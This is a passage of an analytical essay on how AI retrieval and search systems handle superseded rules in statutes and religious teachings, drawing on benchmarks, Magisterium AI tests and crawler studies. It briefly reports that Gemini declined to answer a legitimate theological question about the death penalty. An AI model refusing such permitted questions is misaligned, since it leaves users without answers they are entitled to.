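Mistral Small ran a search for only 39 of 191 news questions, but it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It had been instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini did not receive this instruction because of a programming error, so the comparison between the two models is not quite fair.

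People who ask about a tradition often give no such cue. "What does the Catholic Church teach about the death penalty?" sounds like a question with a settled answer. The user may not know that the teaching has changed, and little in the question would prompt a model trained mostly on the older teaching to check. If the results for news carry over, models will tend to skip the search when they are highly confident in an outdated answer.

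A query can also carry an old assumption into the search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) analyzed how search agents, which are models that run many searches in a row, handled difficult research puzzles, and traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. For every model tested, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from a document it had found, and the share rose as the search went on. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

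These figures may exaggerate the problem for simple questions, because guessing and checking is a sensible way to solve a puzzle. But the method is risky when the guess is a superseded rule. A query that uses the 1997 wording of the Catechism will match pages that still have it, and a model can easily mistake them for confirmation. Later queries may correct the mistake. Amani and colleagues found that successive queries became more specific about dates, places and names, and increasingly used terms from earlier results.

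### Ranking, and the pull of a later date

Many search systems rank passages by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding d, a common measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This is a good way to find the right section of a legal code and a poor way to find the right version of it. The old and new versions of the rule in section 574b say almost the same thing, apart from the form that the objection must take. Both will therefore score about equally well against the tenant's question.

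Some systems then give the best matches to a language model, called a reranker, which reorders them. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether rerankers prefer newer documents. Seven models each ranked 100 passages for every query in two standard test collections. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the top passage appeared to come from 1926. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved 95 places.

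This is a modest effect, since a ranking decided entirely by date would have moved the average forward by 90 years. The design also inflates the effect, because the passages ranked in the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. Fang and colleagues did not repeat the test with the dates in the opposite order.

A second test used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. It assigned a 1980 date to the passage a model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. Llama 3 8B changed its preference in about 25 per cent of pairs, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B in about 9 per cent. All the models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, and newer rerankers may be less sensitive to dates.

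A mild preference for later dates helps the tenant, who needs the current rule, but harms anyone who needs an older one. It can also mislead people about what the current rule is. Fang and colleagues point out that most updates to web pages are minor edits that reset the displayed date without changing the substance. If a parish corrects a spelling mistake on a page with the 1997 paragraph, the old teaching may look new.

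### Passages that contradict each other

A search of the open web usually returns old and new accounts together. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of questions whose answers have changed, models did fairly well when the search returned only current, relevant passages. Adding outdated passages lowered their accuracy considerably, and outdated passages alone did more harm than having no relevant passage. Without a relevant passage, a model may answer "I don't know", but an outdated page gives it a definite wrong answer and a source to cite.

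More recent models still have this weakness. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on questions about fast-changing facts. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34 to 65 per cent. To explain the remaining errors, the researchers repeated the questions with only the pages that contained the answer. If a model then answered correctly but failed again when they restored the other search results, they attributed the error to distraction. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main problem for both models, and it occurred even when the search had found everything the model needed.

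Telling a model to trust the newest page would not solve this. One of Hu and colleagues' examples concerns who has won the most Album of the Year awards. A 2026 page, newer than the one with the answer, correctly lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, but the question also covers sound engineers, some of whom have won more. An unreliable site may also republish an old answer under a new date. Religious sources offer many chances for the same mistake. Neither Pope Leo's October 2026 statement on the death penalty nor a later blog post about it replaces the text of paragraph 2267, though both are newer.

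### When the passage contradicts stored knowledge

A correct passage helps only if the model relies on it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often five models rely on supplied text by putting a false statement before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false statement 99 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98 per cent.

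The models accepted false statements less often in another version of the test, where each model gave its own answer before reading that a new source disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false statement 85 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 84 per cent and DeepSeek V3 only 53 per cent. Four of the five models were clearly less likely to accept false statements about well-known facts than about obscure ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 95 per cent of those about obscure facts but only 72 per cent of those about well-known ones.

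The wording of the instructions had the largest effect. Every model followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document, but Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the same document in fewer than 8 per cent of cases when told to use their own knowledge.

These rates measure deference to the documents rather than accuracy, because the documents were false. They also overstate how readily models give up something they know, since without a document the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly and so often had no correct answer to give up. Still, the results suggest that a current model will not usually ignore a clear statement of a new rule. The risk seems greater in a long conversation in which the model has already explained the old rule, especially if that rule is famous.

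Retrieval may work less well for facts that change. In her keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) reported that her group had found supplied text less likely to change models' answers about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change. Users would want the reverse. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he used the number of edits to a subject's database entry as a sign of change, but most of his questions concerned stable facts, such as the director of a film. The group's experiment is from 2024, and neither study covers a rule that a community has revised once after many years.

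Augenstein also warned that invented conflicts exaggerate how often models resist a passage, because real searches rarely return text that directly contradicts them. Her group found that models made more use of assertive, to-the-point pages, such as those of fact-checkers. A community could therefore state its revisions explicitly. For example, a notice on the Vatican's page that paragraph 2267 replaced an earlier text in 2018 would probably help a model more than the revised wording alone.

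Even a model that follows the passage may add things from memory. Amani and colleagues split search-based answers into individual claims and found that at least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in any page the search had returned. These claims were also the least accurate. A model could therefore quote the 2018 paragraph correctly and then explain it with reasons that belong to the 1997 version.

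### The German statute experiment

Prior and colleagues tested these steps together on German statutes. They took dated versions of provisions from six federal laws and had Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions whose answers were meant to depend on which version applied. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the questions and kept 312. They rejected many because the change was only editorial or because both versions led to the same result.

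Of the questions that remained, 115 concern amendments made after the tested models' training data ended, like the one about the tenant's email. Another 113 require an older version of a single provision. In one of these, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one was available. The order was unlawful then, but a change in the law that August would have allowed it. The other 84 combine several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

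Each model answered from its stored knowledge alone, with web search, and in two settings that supplied provisions from a curated corpus of dated statutes. In those two settings, software first found the date in the question and removed every version not in force on that day. It then either selected passages by cosine similarity or let the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents.

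A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. Its marks agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks for the outcome and, in brackets, for applying the right version.

| Model and questions | Stored knowledge | Web search | Curated, by similarity | Curated, by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, later amendments | 40 (14) | 47 (17) | 83 (75) | 83 (73) |
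| Claude Sonnet 3.7, later amendments | 24 (5) | 63 (56) | 87 (70) | 83 (71) |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older version of one provision | 50 (35) | 47 (45) | 73 (56) | 73 (48) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version of one provision | 35 (15) | 64 (63) | 79 (73) | 81 (68) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older version of one provision | 37 (12) | 40 (15) | 50 (48) | 44 (47) |

The 40 per cent for ChatGPT-5.1 is worse than it looks, because many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful, and guessing would get about half of those right. None of its 115 answers from stored knowledge got full marks for legal reasoning. It also never declined to answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

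On later amendments, web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score for the right version from 5 to 56 per cent, but ChatGPT-5.1's only from 14 to 17. Prior and colleagues let the models decide whether to search, so ChatGPT-5.1 may have searched too rarely or found the wrong pages.

Web search was also less reliable for older law. When the researchers split the historical questions at 30 October 2014, models using web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the later half. In the other settings, the differences were not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap to search engines that favour fresh content, but they call their overall evidence for recency bias mixed. Older versions of a statute may also be harder to find online, which would produce the same gap without any preference for newer pages.

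The two ways of selecting passages from the curated corpus did about equally well, but accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions, though they do not say by how much. The search method therefore seems to have mattered less than the filter. This fits how embeddings work, since different versions of a provision get nearly the same similarity score, and without the filter any of them can be retrieved.

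These results largely support Prior and colleagues' claim about the Statutory Research Assistant, that updating the corpus is enough. A good corpus can more than make up for a model's outdated knowledge. With the dated statutes in front of it, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on 83 to 87 per cent of questions about law it had never learned. *RAGStress* (2026), a test of retrieval from good and damaged collections, shows a similar benefit. Its five models answered between 42 and 87 per cent of the questions correctly without documents, and at least 98.6 per cent with clean documents. When the researchers corrupted the documents, accuracy fell by 10 to 71 points, and several models did worse than they had with no documents. Retrieval can therefore make answers less accurate if the corpus is neglected.

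The German experiment also had favourable conditions. Every question contained a date that software could find, and the corpus included the relevant versions. Even so, at most about half of the answers on later amendments got full marks for reasoning.

### Understanding what a later text does to an earlier one

When a statute has dated versions, the model doesn't have to work out which text replaced which, because an editor has already recorded it. In case law and many religious traditions, a reader has to work this out from the documents, which is difficult. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one, meaning the Court declared it no longer binding. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, so the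 models didn't have to find it. Half of these texts were longer than 17,600 words.

When asked which case or cases the decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5 71 per cent. The other three models scored between 1 and 33 per cent. Some answers were incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier cases, but one model's answer included only one of them. Other answers gave a case that the opinion merely mentioned. One answer listed a 1925 case as overruled by a 1914 decision, although the 1925 case did not appear in the text.

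Simplifying the question did not reliably make the task easier. Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5's answer was no for 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was "unknown" for 131. When asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered no every time. The dates alone are enough to answer that question, so the perfect scores are not evidence that the models understood the opinions.

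The models also did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 correctly identified the overruled cases for 82 per cent of decisions since 1954 but only 35 per cent of those before 1882, though the second figure is rough because the early group has just 17 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar legal language and citation styles are the cause. The same difficulty would affect a model reading a medieval commentary or the texts of an early council, whose language is even further from modern usage.

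These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably read long opinions better. But models can still have difficulty when the change is described to them directly. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models an explanation of how a rule of Korean law had changed and a summary of a decided case. The model had to choose, from four options, which timing of the offence and the trial would lead to the same result. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 was right 75 per cent of the time when the new rule governed and 43 per cent when the old one did. At the highest setting, the figures were 77 and 49 per cent. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 82 and 72 per cent at low effort. A model that retrieves an up-to-date page explaining the change may therefore still fail to apply the older rule to an older case.

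### What can replace the date filter

The date filter in the German experiment follows a simple rule. If version i of a provision took effect on date sᵢ and ceased to apply on date eᵢ, a question about date t keeps version i only when

sᵢ ≤ t < eᵢ.

For a question about the juror in 2005, the same filter would keep only the 1997 wording of paragraph 2267. The filter needs a start and end date for every version, and a way to identify which date in the question counts. Jung and colleagues' cases have at least two, since the rule can depend on when the offence took place and when the trial did. Transitional provisions, like the one for South Korean firms, can keep an old rule in force for some people after its end date.

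Many traditions have no such list of versions, and the publication date of each page is a poor substitute. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose designers had to hide later information from a model. They could not rely on the stated dates of web pages because publishers often add new material under the original date, so they had a second model read each search result and discard any that described later events. This can work for news, but a page that states an old teaching in the present tense may not mention any event that would date it. The US bishops' outdated chapter would have passed such a check for any date after 1997.

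A system could also look for documents that state what they replace. The 2018 letter from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith does this for the Catechism, and it is much shorter than a Supreme Court opinion, so a current model should be able to handle it. The method fails when a community changes its practice without announcing it, as when a congregation gradually stops enforcing its dress rule.

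For changes of that kind, somebody has to write the history that the filter needs. An editor could record each reading with the groups that hold it, the evidence for it, and the earliest and latest dates it may have begun. Suppose visitors to the congregation describe the old dress rule in 2015 and report in 2021 that it is gone. For a question about 2018, the system should retrieve both accounts, and the answer should make clear that the date of the change is uncertain. For a question about today, it should retrieve the later account and the year someone last checked it.

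Rules that divide a community need a different kind of entry. If two schools of religious law hold opposite readings today, both meet the date condition, so the system has to ask which school the user follows or report both readings. A filter that returned only one version would hide the dispute. Who edits the entries also matters more here than in statute law, because each school may describe the other's reading as superseded.

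Nobody has yet measured how well such records would work. Jung and colleagues excluded gradual and disputed changes so that each question would have one defensible answer, and Zhang and colleagues included only cases that the Court had expressly overruled. The high scores for curated retrieval were therefore measured on the changes that are easiest to date.

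## Whose sources are retrieved as the voice of a tradition

A retrieval system can find the current version of a rule only if that version is in its collection. Suppose the scholars of a mosque change their advice on a point of ritual and explain the change after Friday prayers. A search cannot find that spoken explanation. If they print it in a Bosnian newsletter, somebody still has to scan the newsletter, and a system searching in English may miss it. If the newsletter goes online, the website may block AI companies' crawlers. A critic's blog post in English may face none of these obstacles and become the only account an AI system has. Better ranking would not help, because the mosque's own account would not be among the documents being ranked.

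Retrieval tends to underrepresent ordinary members more than official bodies that have a press office and translators. Members' views often appear only in online forums, where those who post may differ from those who don't. A collection can therefore contain a community's latest ruling but almost nothing about how its members have received it.

### What crawlers miss

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) drew 10,000 names at random from the register of Slovak web addresses to see which sites were missing from Common Crawl, a major source of training text. Of the 7,787 that responded, only 2,010 appeared in Common Crawl's copies from July to September 2026. Some of the missing sites were probably placeholder pages, and Common Crawl may have copied others in earlier months. Fewer than 3 per cent of the missing sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, so deliberate refusal explains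 little of the gap.

Site owners can refuse AI training in robots.txt, a file that crawlers are supposed to read before copying anything. Lawenda found that, across 3.4 million sites in five central European countries, the share refusing AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Popular sites refused between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited sites worldwide blocked the crawler that gathers OpenAI's training data.

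Sites that block AI crawlers are often the ones a reader would most want included. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 61.3 per cent of the reputable ones had instructions for at least one AI crawler, compared with 12.3 per cent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites were also far more likely to restrict access. If religious publishers behave like news publishers, a church press that blocks crawlers to protect sales of its catechism will leave AI systems to rely on amateur sites that copied the previous edition.

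Often the owner has not made the decision. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, writes the robots.txt file for its customers, and in August or September 2026 it began adding a line that allows search but refuses AI training. Owners can change the setting, but about 60 per cent of Shoptet's Czech shops have the line, and this default accounts for 78 per cent of the Czech refusals that Lawenda found. A parish that uses a website builder could likewise refuse AI training without knowing it.

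With such a line in place, an AI search engine may still retrieve the parish's new notice, while the next model trains without it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar difference among popular sites, only 6.0 to 6.5 per cent of which blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search. Retrieval may therefore reach current community sources that retraining does not.

### Which sites AI search cites

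Each answer then cites only a few of the sites in the collection. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected links to 7,675 websites from the answers. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8 per cent of all citations, while about 59 per cent of sites were cited only once.

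To summarise this inequality, Allaham and Diakopoulos used the Gini index. If site i receives xᵢ citations, and n sites receive x̄ citations on average, the index is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The index is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single site receives them all. The four engines together scored 0.68, and individually they ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT. The calculation leaves out sites with no citations, so the index understates inequality across the whole web. Still, three-quarters of the citations went to sites outside the top 25, so the selection is less narrow than critics of AI search might expect.

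On these subjects, government sites received a third of the citations within the top 25, Wikipedia 15 per cent, and Reddit and YouTube together about 9 per cent. Sunni Islam has no central office whose website could serve as a comparable official source. According to *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), AI answers about Islam rely heavily on a small group of prominent websites, and on contemporary issues they often agree with IslamQA, SeekersGuidance and the Yaqeen Institute. Reddit's forum on Islam is also a common source. These organisations influence the answers because they have a strong presence online, so a scholar in Mali who teaches thousands of people in person has no comparable influence.

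Developers of specialised chatbots could correct this by choosing sources more carefully, but users often cannot tell whether they have. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed a range of these chatbots. Some use only one kind of text, such as QuranGPT, which uses the Qur'an, and HadithGPT, which uses reports of what the Prophet said and did. Others, including IslamicGPT and Shaykh.AI, come with little information about their data or models. A user who receives a ruling from one of these cannot easily find out whose reading it is, or from what year.

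### A Catholic corpus

Catholicism does have a central office, and the company Longbeard has built a retrieval system around its documents. Longbeard's founder, the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched the system in 2023 as Magisterium AI, after the Latin word for the Church's teaching authority. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* notes that the Vatican has not formally approved it. The system searches a curated corpus and gives references with its answers, but it uses existing Gemini and GPT models, according to *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*, so what those models learned in training can still affect the answers.

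At first the corpus contained only official Church documents. In Religion News Service's August 2023 article *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine*, Philip Larrey, the priest who chaired the product's advisory board, said this made it reliable. "It's never going to give you a wrong or false answer," he said.

The corpus has since grown and broadened. It had 3,600 documents in September 2023. By 2024, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*, it held more than 5,700 official documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) gives a total of 26,323 for April 2025, and ThePrint reported more than 32,000 in 2026. Longbeard takes suggestions from users through a form on its site and works with pontifical universities in Rome to digitise their libraries.

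Many of the newly added documents are very old, but they can still change how a tradition reads its past. The Pontifical Oriental Institute has been digitising its archives for the corpus, including Syriac manuscripts that came to Rome from Syria during the war. Its rector, David Nazar, told Religion News Service that years of research there had led scholars to reconsider Nestorius, a bishop whom the Council of Ephesus condemned as a heretic in 431. They concluded that his opponents had largely misunderstood him, which has brought the Catholic Church closer to his present-day followers. Nazar expects AI to make such research much faster, but only a corpus that includes older texts could support it.

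In *Another Conversation with Magisterium AI* (2024), Shadle recalls testing the system in the summer of 2023. When he asked for the view of a historical figure such as Thomas Aquinas on an issue like religious liberty, it answered with current Church teaching. This evidence is anecdotal, drawn from one person's questions to an early version. Shadle called the result a bias towards recent documents, but the original, official-only corpus may simply have lacked Aquinas's own works, in which case no change to the ranking could have retrieved them. Longbeard later added a mode that searches historical works, including those of Aquinas and Augustine.

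Official texts also leave many ordinary questions unanswered. Ang, a theologian in Rome, studied Magisterium AI with Longbeard's cooperation and had access to feedback from more than 350 users. Over 11 per cent of the feedback entries concerned the corpus, more than any other subject. More than 6 per cent said that official documents were not enough for questions about Scripture, moral theology, liturgy or Church history, many of which the Church has never ruled on. When Ang asked why the Holy Spirit had to come after Jesus's ascension, the system cited a papal encyclical and other official texts in seven rather vague paragraphs. He found a better explanation in two paragraphs on Catholic Answers, a website that explains and defends the faith.

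Another user wanted the corpus to exclude informal statements, such as the interviews popes give on aeroplanes. Ang disagrees, arguing that a statement's authority depends on what the pope teaches, not where he says it. Francis similarly told an interviewer in 2014 that his regular statements and homilies were part of the Church's teaching. The choice affects how current the corpus is, because a pope may announce a position in a speech well before it appears in a formal document, as Francis did with the death penalty.

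When documents disagree, the system needs a rule for ranking them. Ang proposes at least three criteria. The first is the "priority of recency", under which the 1983 Code of Canon Law should outrank the 1917 Code, and the revised paragraph on the death penalty should replace the old one. This works when one text formally replaces another, but less well for his example of a 2007 document on the salvation of unbaptised infants, which he would rank above the older idea of limbo. The document came from the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican and does not itself issue binding teaching, so its later date is little evidence of its authority. Ang himself wants the older idea kept available for theological study.

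### Four schools of law, all valid

An AI that retrieves from an up-to-date corpus can still give a Sunni Muslim a ruling from a school of law they don't follow. The Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools recognise one another as equally valid but often rule differently on the same question. A Maliki who asks about marriage or prayer usually wants the Maliki answer but may not think to say so.

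*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tests which school of Islamic law a model falls back on when the question does not specify one. It includes 800 multiple-choice questions in which each of the four options is correct according to a different school. One question asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. Under the other three, which differ slightly in wording, it is invalid or void.

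A model without a preference should choose each school about 200 times. Abdelaal and colleagues measured departures from this with the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (O − 200)² / 200,

where O is the number of times the model chose a school and the sum covers the four schools. Gemini 3 Flash was almost perfectly even, with a value of 0.32. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6 per cent of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi one 32 to 33 per cent of the time. With 26 models in the test, some would look biased by chance, so the researchers lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.05/26, or about 0.0019. Only Claude Opus 4.5, with a value of 16.06, still counted as biased.

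These figures are inconsistent if every model answered all 800 questions. A share of 35.6 per cent for one school would then give GPT-5.1 a value of at least 48, three times that of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 could have missed the stricter threshold only if the calculation used fewer than about 250 answers. Until someone resolves this, the safest conclusion is that the models do not all default to the same school.

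The explanation for the Hanafi preference is also doubtful. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models learned from text from the Gulf, where they say the Hanafi school predominates. But Saudi courts traditionally follow the Hanbali school, and the main Hanafi regions are Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia.

An even spread may not be the right goal either. A model that chooses each school a quarter of the time will give a Maliki user the Maliki ruling for only about one question in four. That user would do better with a model known to favour Maliki rulings, and better still with one that prompts the user to name a school. The test cannot reward such a prompt because the model must reply with a single letter. A model's choice also doesn't always show which school it is following. In the question about the guardian, three options treat the marriage as invalid and are nearly equivalent,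 so small differences in wording may determine which of them a model chooses.

Naming the school in the question helps, but models still make mistakes. On the benchmark's 3,200 questions about Islamic law with one correct answer, many of which specify a school, the best model scored 89 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73. A common error was to give the ruling of a different school.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model is current, because all the legal questions come from one encyclopedia, by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri, who died in 1941. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that it has limited coverage of minority opinions, regional differences and contemporary *ijtihad*, the independent reasoning jurists use to reach new rulings.

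*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) presents FiqhQA, a benchmark that has the same limit by design. Its 120 questions, in Arabic and English, draw on the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, and each has an answer for all four schools. One question is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe this prayer, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. Every model tested did worse in Arabic than in English, even though the encyclopedia is in Arabic. Part of the difference may come from the marking, because the model that marked the answers agreed less with human markers in Arabic.

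Atif and colleagues covered established rulings and left out fatwas, scholars' opinions on particular questions, because fatwas depend more on context. But scholars in a living tradition often respond to events through fatwas. In 2020, for example, many Islamic authorities told Muslims to stay away from Friday prayers during the pandemic, though no school had withdrawn its ruling that the prayer is normally obligatory for men. A model could answer every question in FiqhQA correctly without knowing about that guidance.

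The evidence that retrieval improves answers about Islam has a similar gap. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) gave models a corpus of the 6,236 verses of the Qur'an and tested them in two settings. In the simpler one, software found the five verses closest in meaning to the question and passed them to the model. In the other, called agentic, the model could search repeatedly, read particular verses and revise its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first model is small and had already received extra training on Islamic questions.

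| Model | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

For example, Qwen3-4B's answer after one search was that the time for the dawn prayer begins around sunrise. After several searches, it retrieved the relevant verse and gave the correct answer, which is that the time begins at true dawn, when the light first becomes distinct from the night. With several searches, an average answer took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.52. The scores are approximate, because they were given by a model whose marks matched those of human markers on only 79 per cent of a sample of 200.

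This is good evidence that retrieval helps models answer from a fixed text. The corpus will never need updating, because Muslims do not revise the Qur'an, but it contains none of their interpretations, and how they interpret and apply the text does change. Bhatia and colleagues also used only questions with one correct answer and left disputed ones to future work.

### The authority of the curator

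The main argument for a community-run corpus is accountability. A Catholic who finds an outdated text in one can complain to the curator, who can replace it. Magisterium AI offers some of this accountability, although a private company runs it. On the open web, crawlers, platform defaults and ranking programs determine the selection, and no single person or body is responsible for the outcome.

The objection is that a curator also decides which side of a live dispute counts as the tradition. Zagano (2025), in a National Catholic Reporter opinion piece, describes asking Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It answered that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained as deacons, relying on two recent articles from a conservative academic journal. Zagano replied that the question was still open and that the Church's synod, a worldwide consultation,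 had been discussing it.

Zagano has long argued for ordaining women as deacons, so she is a party to this dispute, and her test is as informal as Shadle's. But her objection to the sources holds whichever side is right, because articles in a journal cannot make a teaching definitive. The system could retrieve these articles because its corpus had expanded beyond official texts, as Ang recommends. A broader corpus lets a system answer many more questions, but the system can then present a scholar's opinion as the Church's teaching unless it marks the standing of each document. More than 4 per cent of the feedback Ang studied consisted of requests to give documents different weight.

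Zagano also noticed a time lag. In November 2025, the system seemed to have no information about the Greek Orthodox Church's ordination of a deaconess in Zimbabwe in May 2024. The cause may be source selection rather than delay, since an Orthodox ordination is not a Catholic document. But the ordination is relevant to the Catholic debate, and a user would see the same omission either way.

Letting users choose the sources would reduce the curator's power. Some users of Magisterium AI have asked for this, but telling the system what to leave out does not always work. In May 2025, Ang asked it about blessings and told it to ignore *Fiducia Supplicans*, a 2023 Vatican declaration that allows informal blessings of same-sex couples. The system cited the declaration anyway. A software filter would be more reliable, as the date filter was for German statutes, but it would also let people remove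 current teaching they dislike and still get an answer that looks Catholic.

Many clergy want AI to report disagreements without settling them. In August 2026, Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* reported a survey of 442 US Protestant pastors. Asked what AI should do where interpretations differ, 60 per cent wanted it to present all the major ones and explain the differences without saying which is correct. Another 10 per cent wanted it to name the best interpretation, and 5 per cent thought it should avoid contested passages. Practising Christians were more divided, with 26 per cent preferring the approach most pastors chose and 26 per cent wanting AI to name the best interpretation.

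Under the pastors' approach, somebody still has to decide which passages are contested and which interpretations are major. As Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology* notes, the survey did not specify any passages, so respondents could have had different ones in mind. The system's answer on women deacons treats the matter as closed, while Zagano considers it contested and would have the system present two positions. A list of recognised schools makes the decision easier for Sunni law, but somebody still had to draw up the list, and *IslamicMMLU* leaves out the Shia schools. A curator can at least publish such decisions and let members challenge them.

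Neither the Islamic benchmarks nor the tests of Magisterium AI track a model's answers across a dated change in religious teaching, so they don't show how quickly a curated system takes in such a change. The closest test is a question that Ang put to several systems in January 2025. He quoted the revised paragraph on the death penalty next to a passage in which Aquinas approves of killing dangerous offenders, and asked how to reconcile them. Magisterium AI, ChatGPT and a Catholic app called Truthly all explained the difference as a development of doctrine, while Gemini declined to answer. Because Ang supplied both texts and said which one was revised, the systems did not have to find the current teaching or recognise that it had changed.

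In a proper test, researchers would ask the same questions, without such hints, before a community publishes a change and at intervals afterwards. They would also record when the new document entered the corpus, to separate a curator's delay in adding it from a model's failure to use it. Ang published links to the dated answers he received, which could serve as a starting point if the Church revises any of the teachings he asked about.

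## What AI-written text does to retraining

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a growing share of new documents, though the arithmetic of old and new documents assumed that people write all of them. A developer who retrains a model on recent pages therefore trains it partly on the output of earlier models, which learned about each tradition from text written before their own cutoffs. If those models repeated an old reading, their pages add to the text that a new reading has to outweigh.

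### How much of the web is AI-written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked English-language pages for the Pew Research Center, drawing 10,000 at random from each of 49 Common Crawl copies of the web dated from January 2021 to July 2026. In the last sample, 10 per cent of pages showed signs that a language model had written or substantially edited them. Many of the other pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35 per cent. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have such a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random selection of the web.

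The detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model. Its developers trained it on human and AI text to score new text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the Pew researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. The score depends on patterns of wording, so it doesn't show who decided on the page's content. If a priest explains a ruling in his own words and then asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, the detector may flag the page.

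The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by humans. The researchers compared it with a commercial version on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96 per cent of them. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most pages are human-written and both detectors rarely flag anything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61.

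Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure from a different archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Using the earliest saved copies of English-language pages in the Internet Archive, they found that about 35 per cent of websites new in mid-2025 were AI-written or AI-assisted. However, they used another Pangram detector, so the two studies may share errors.

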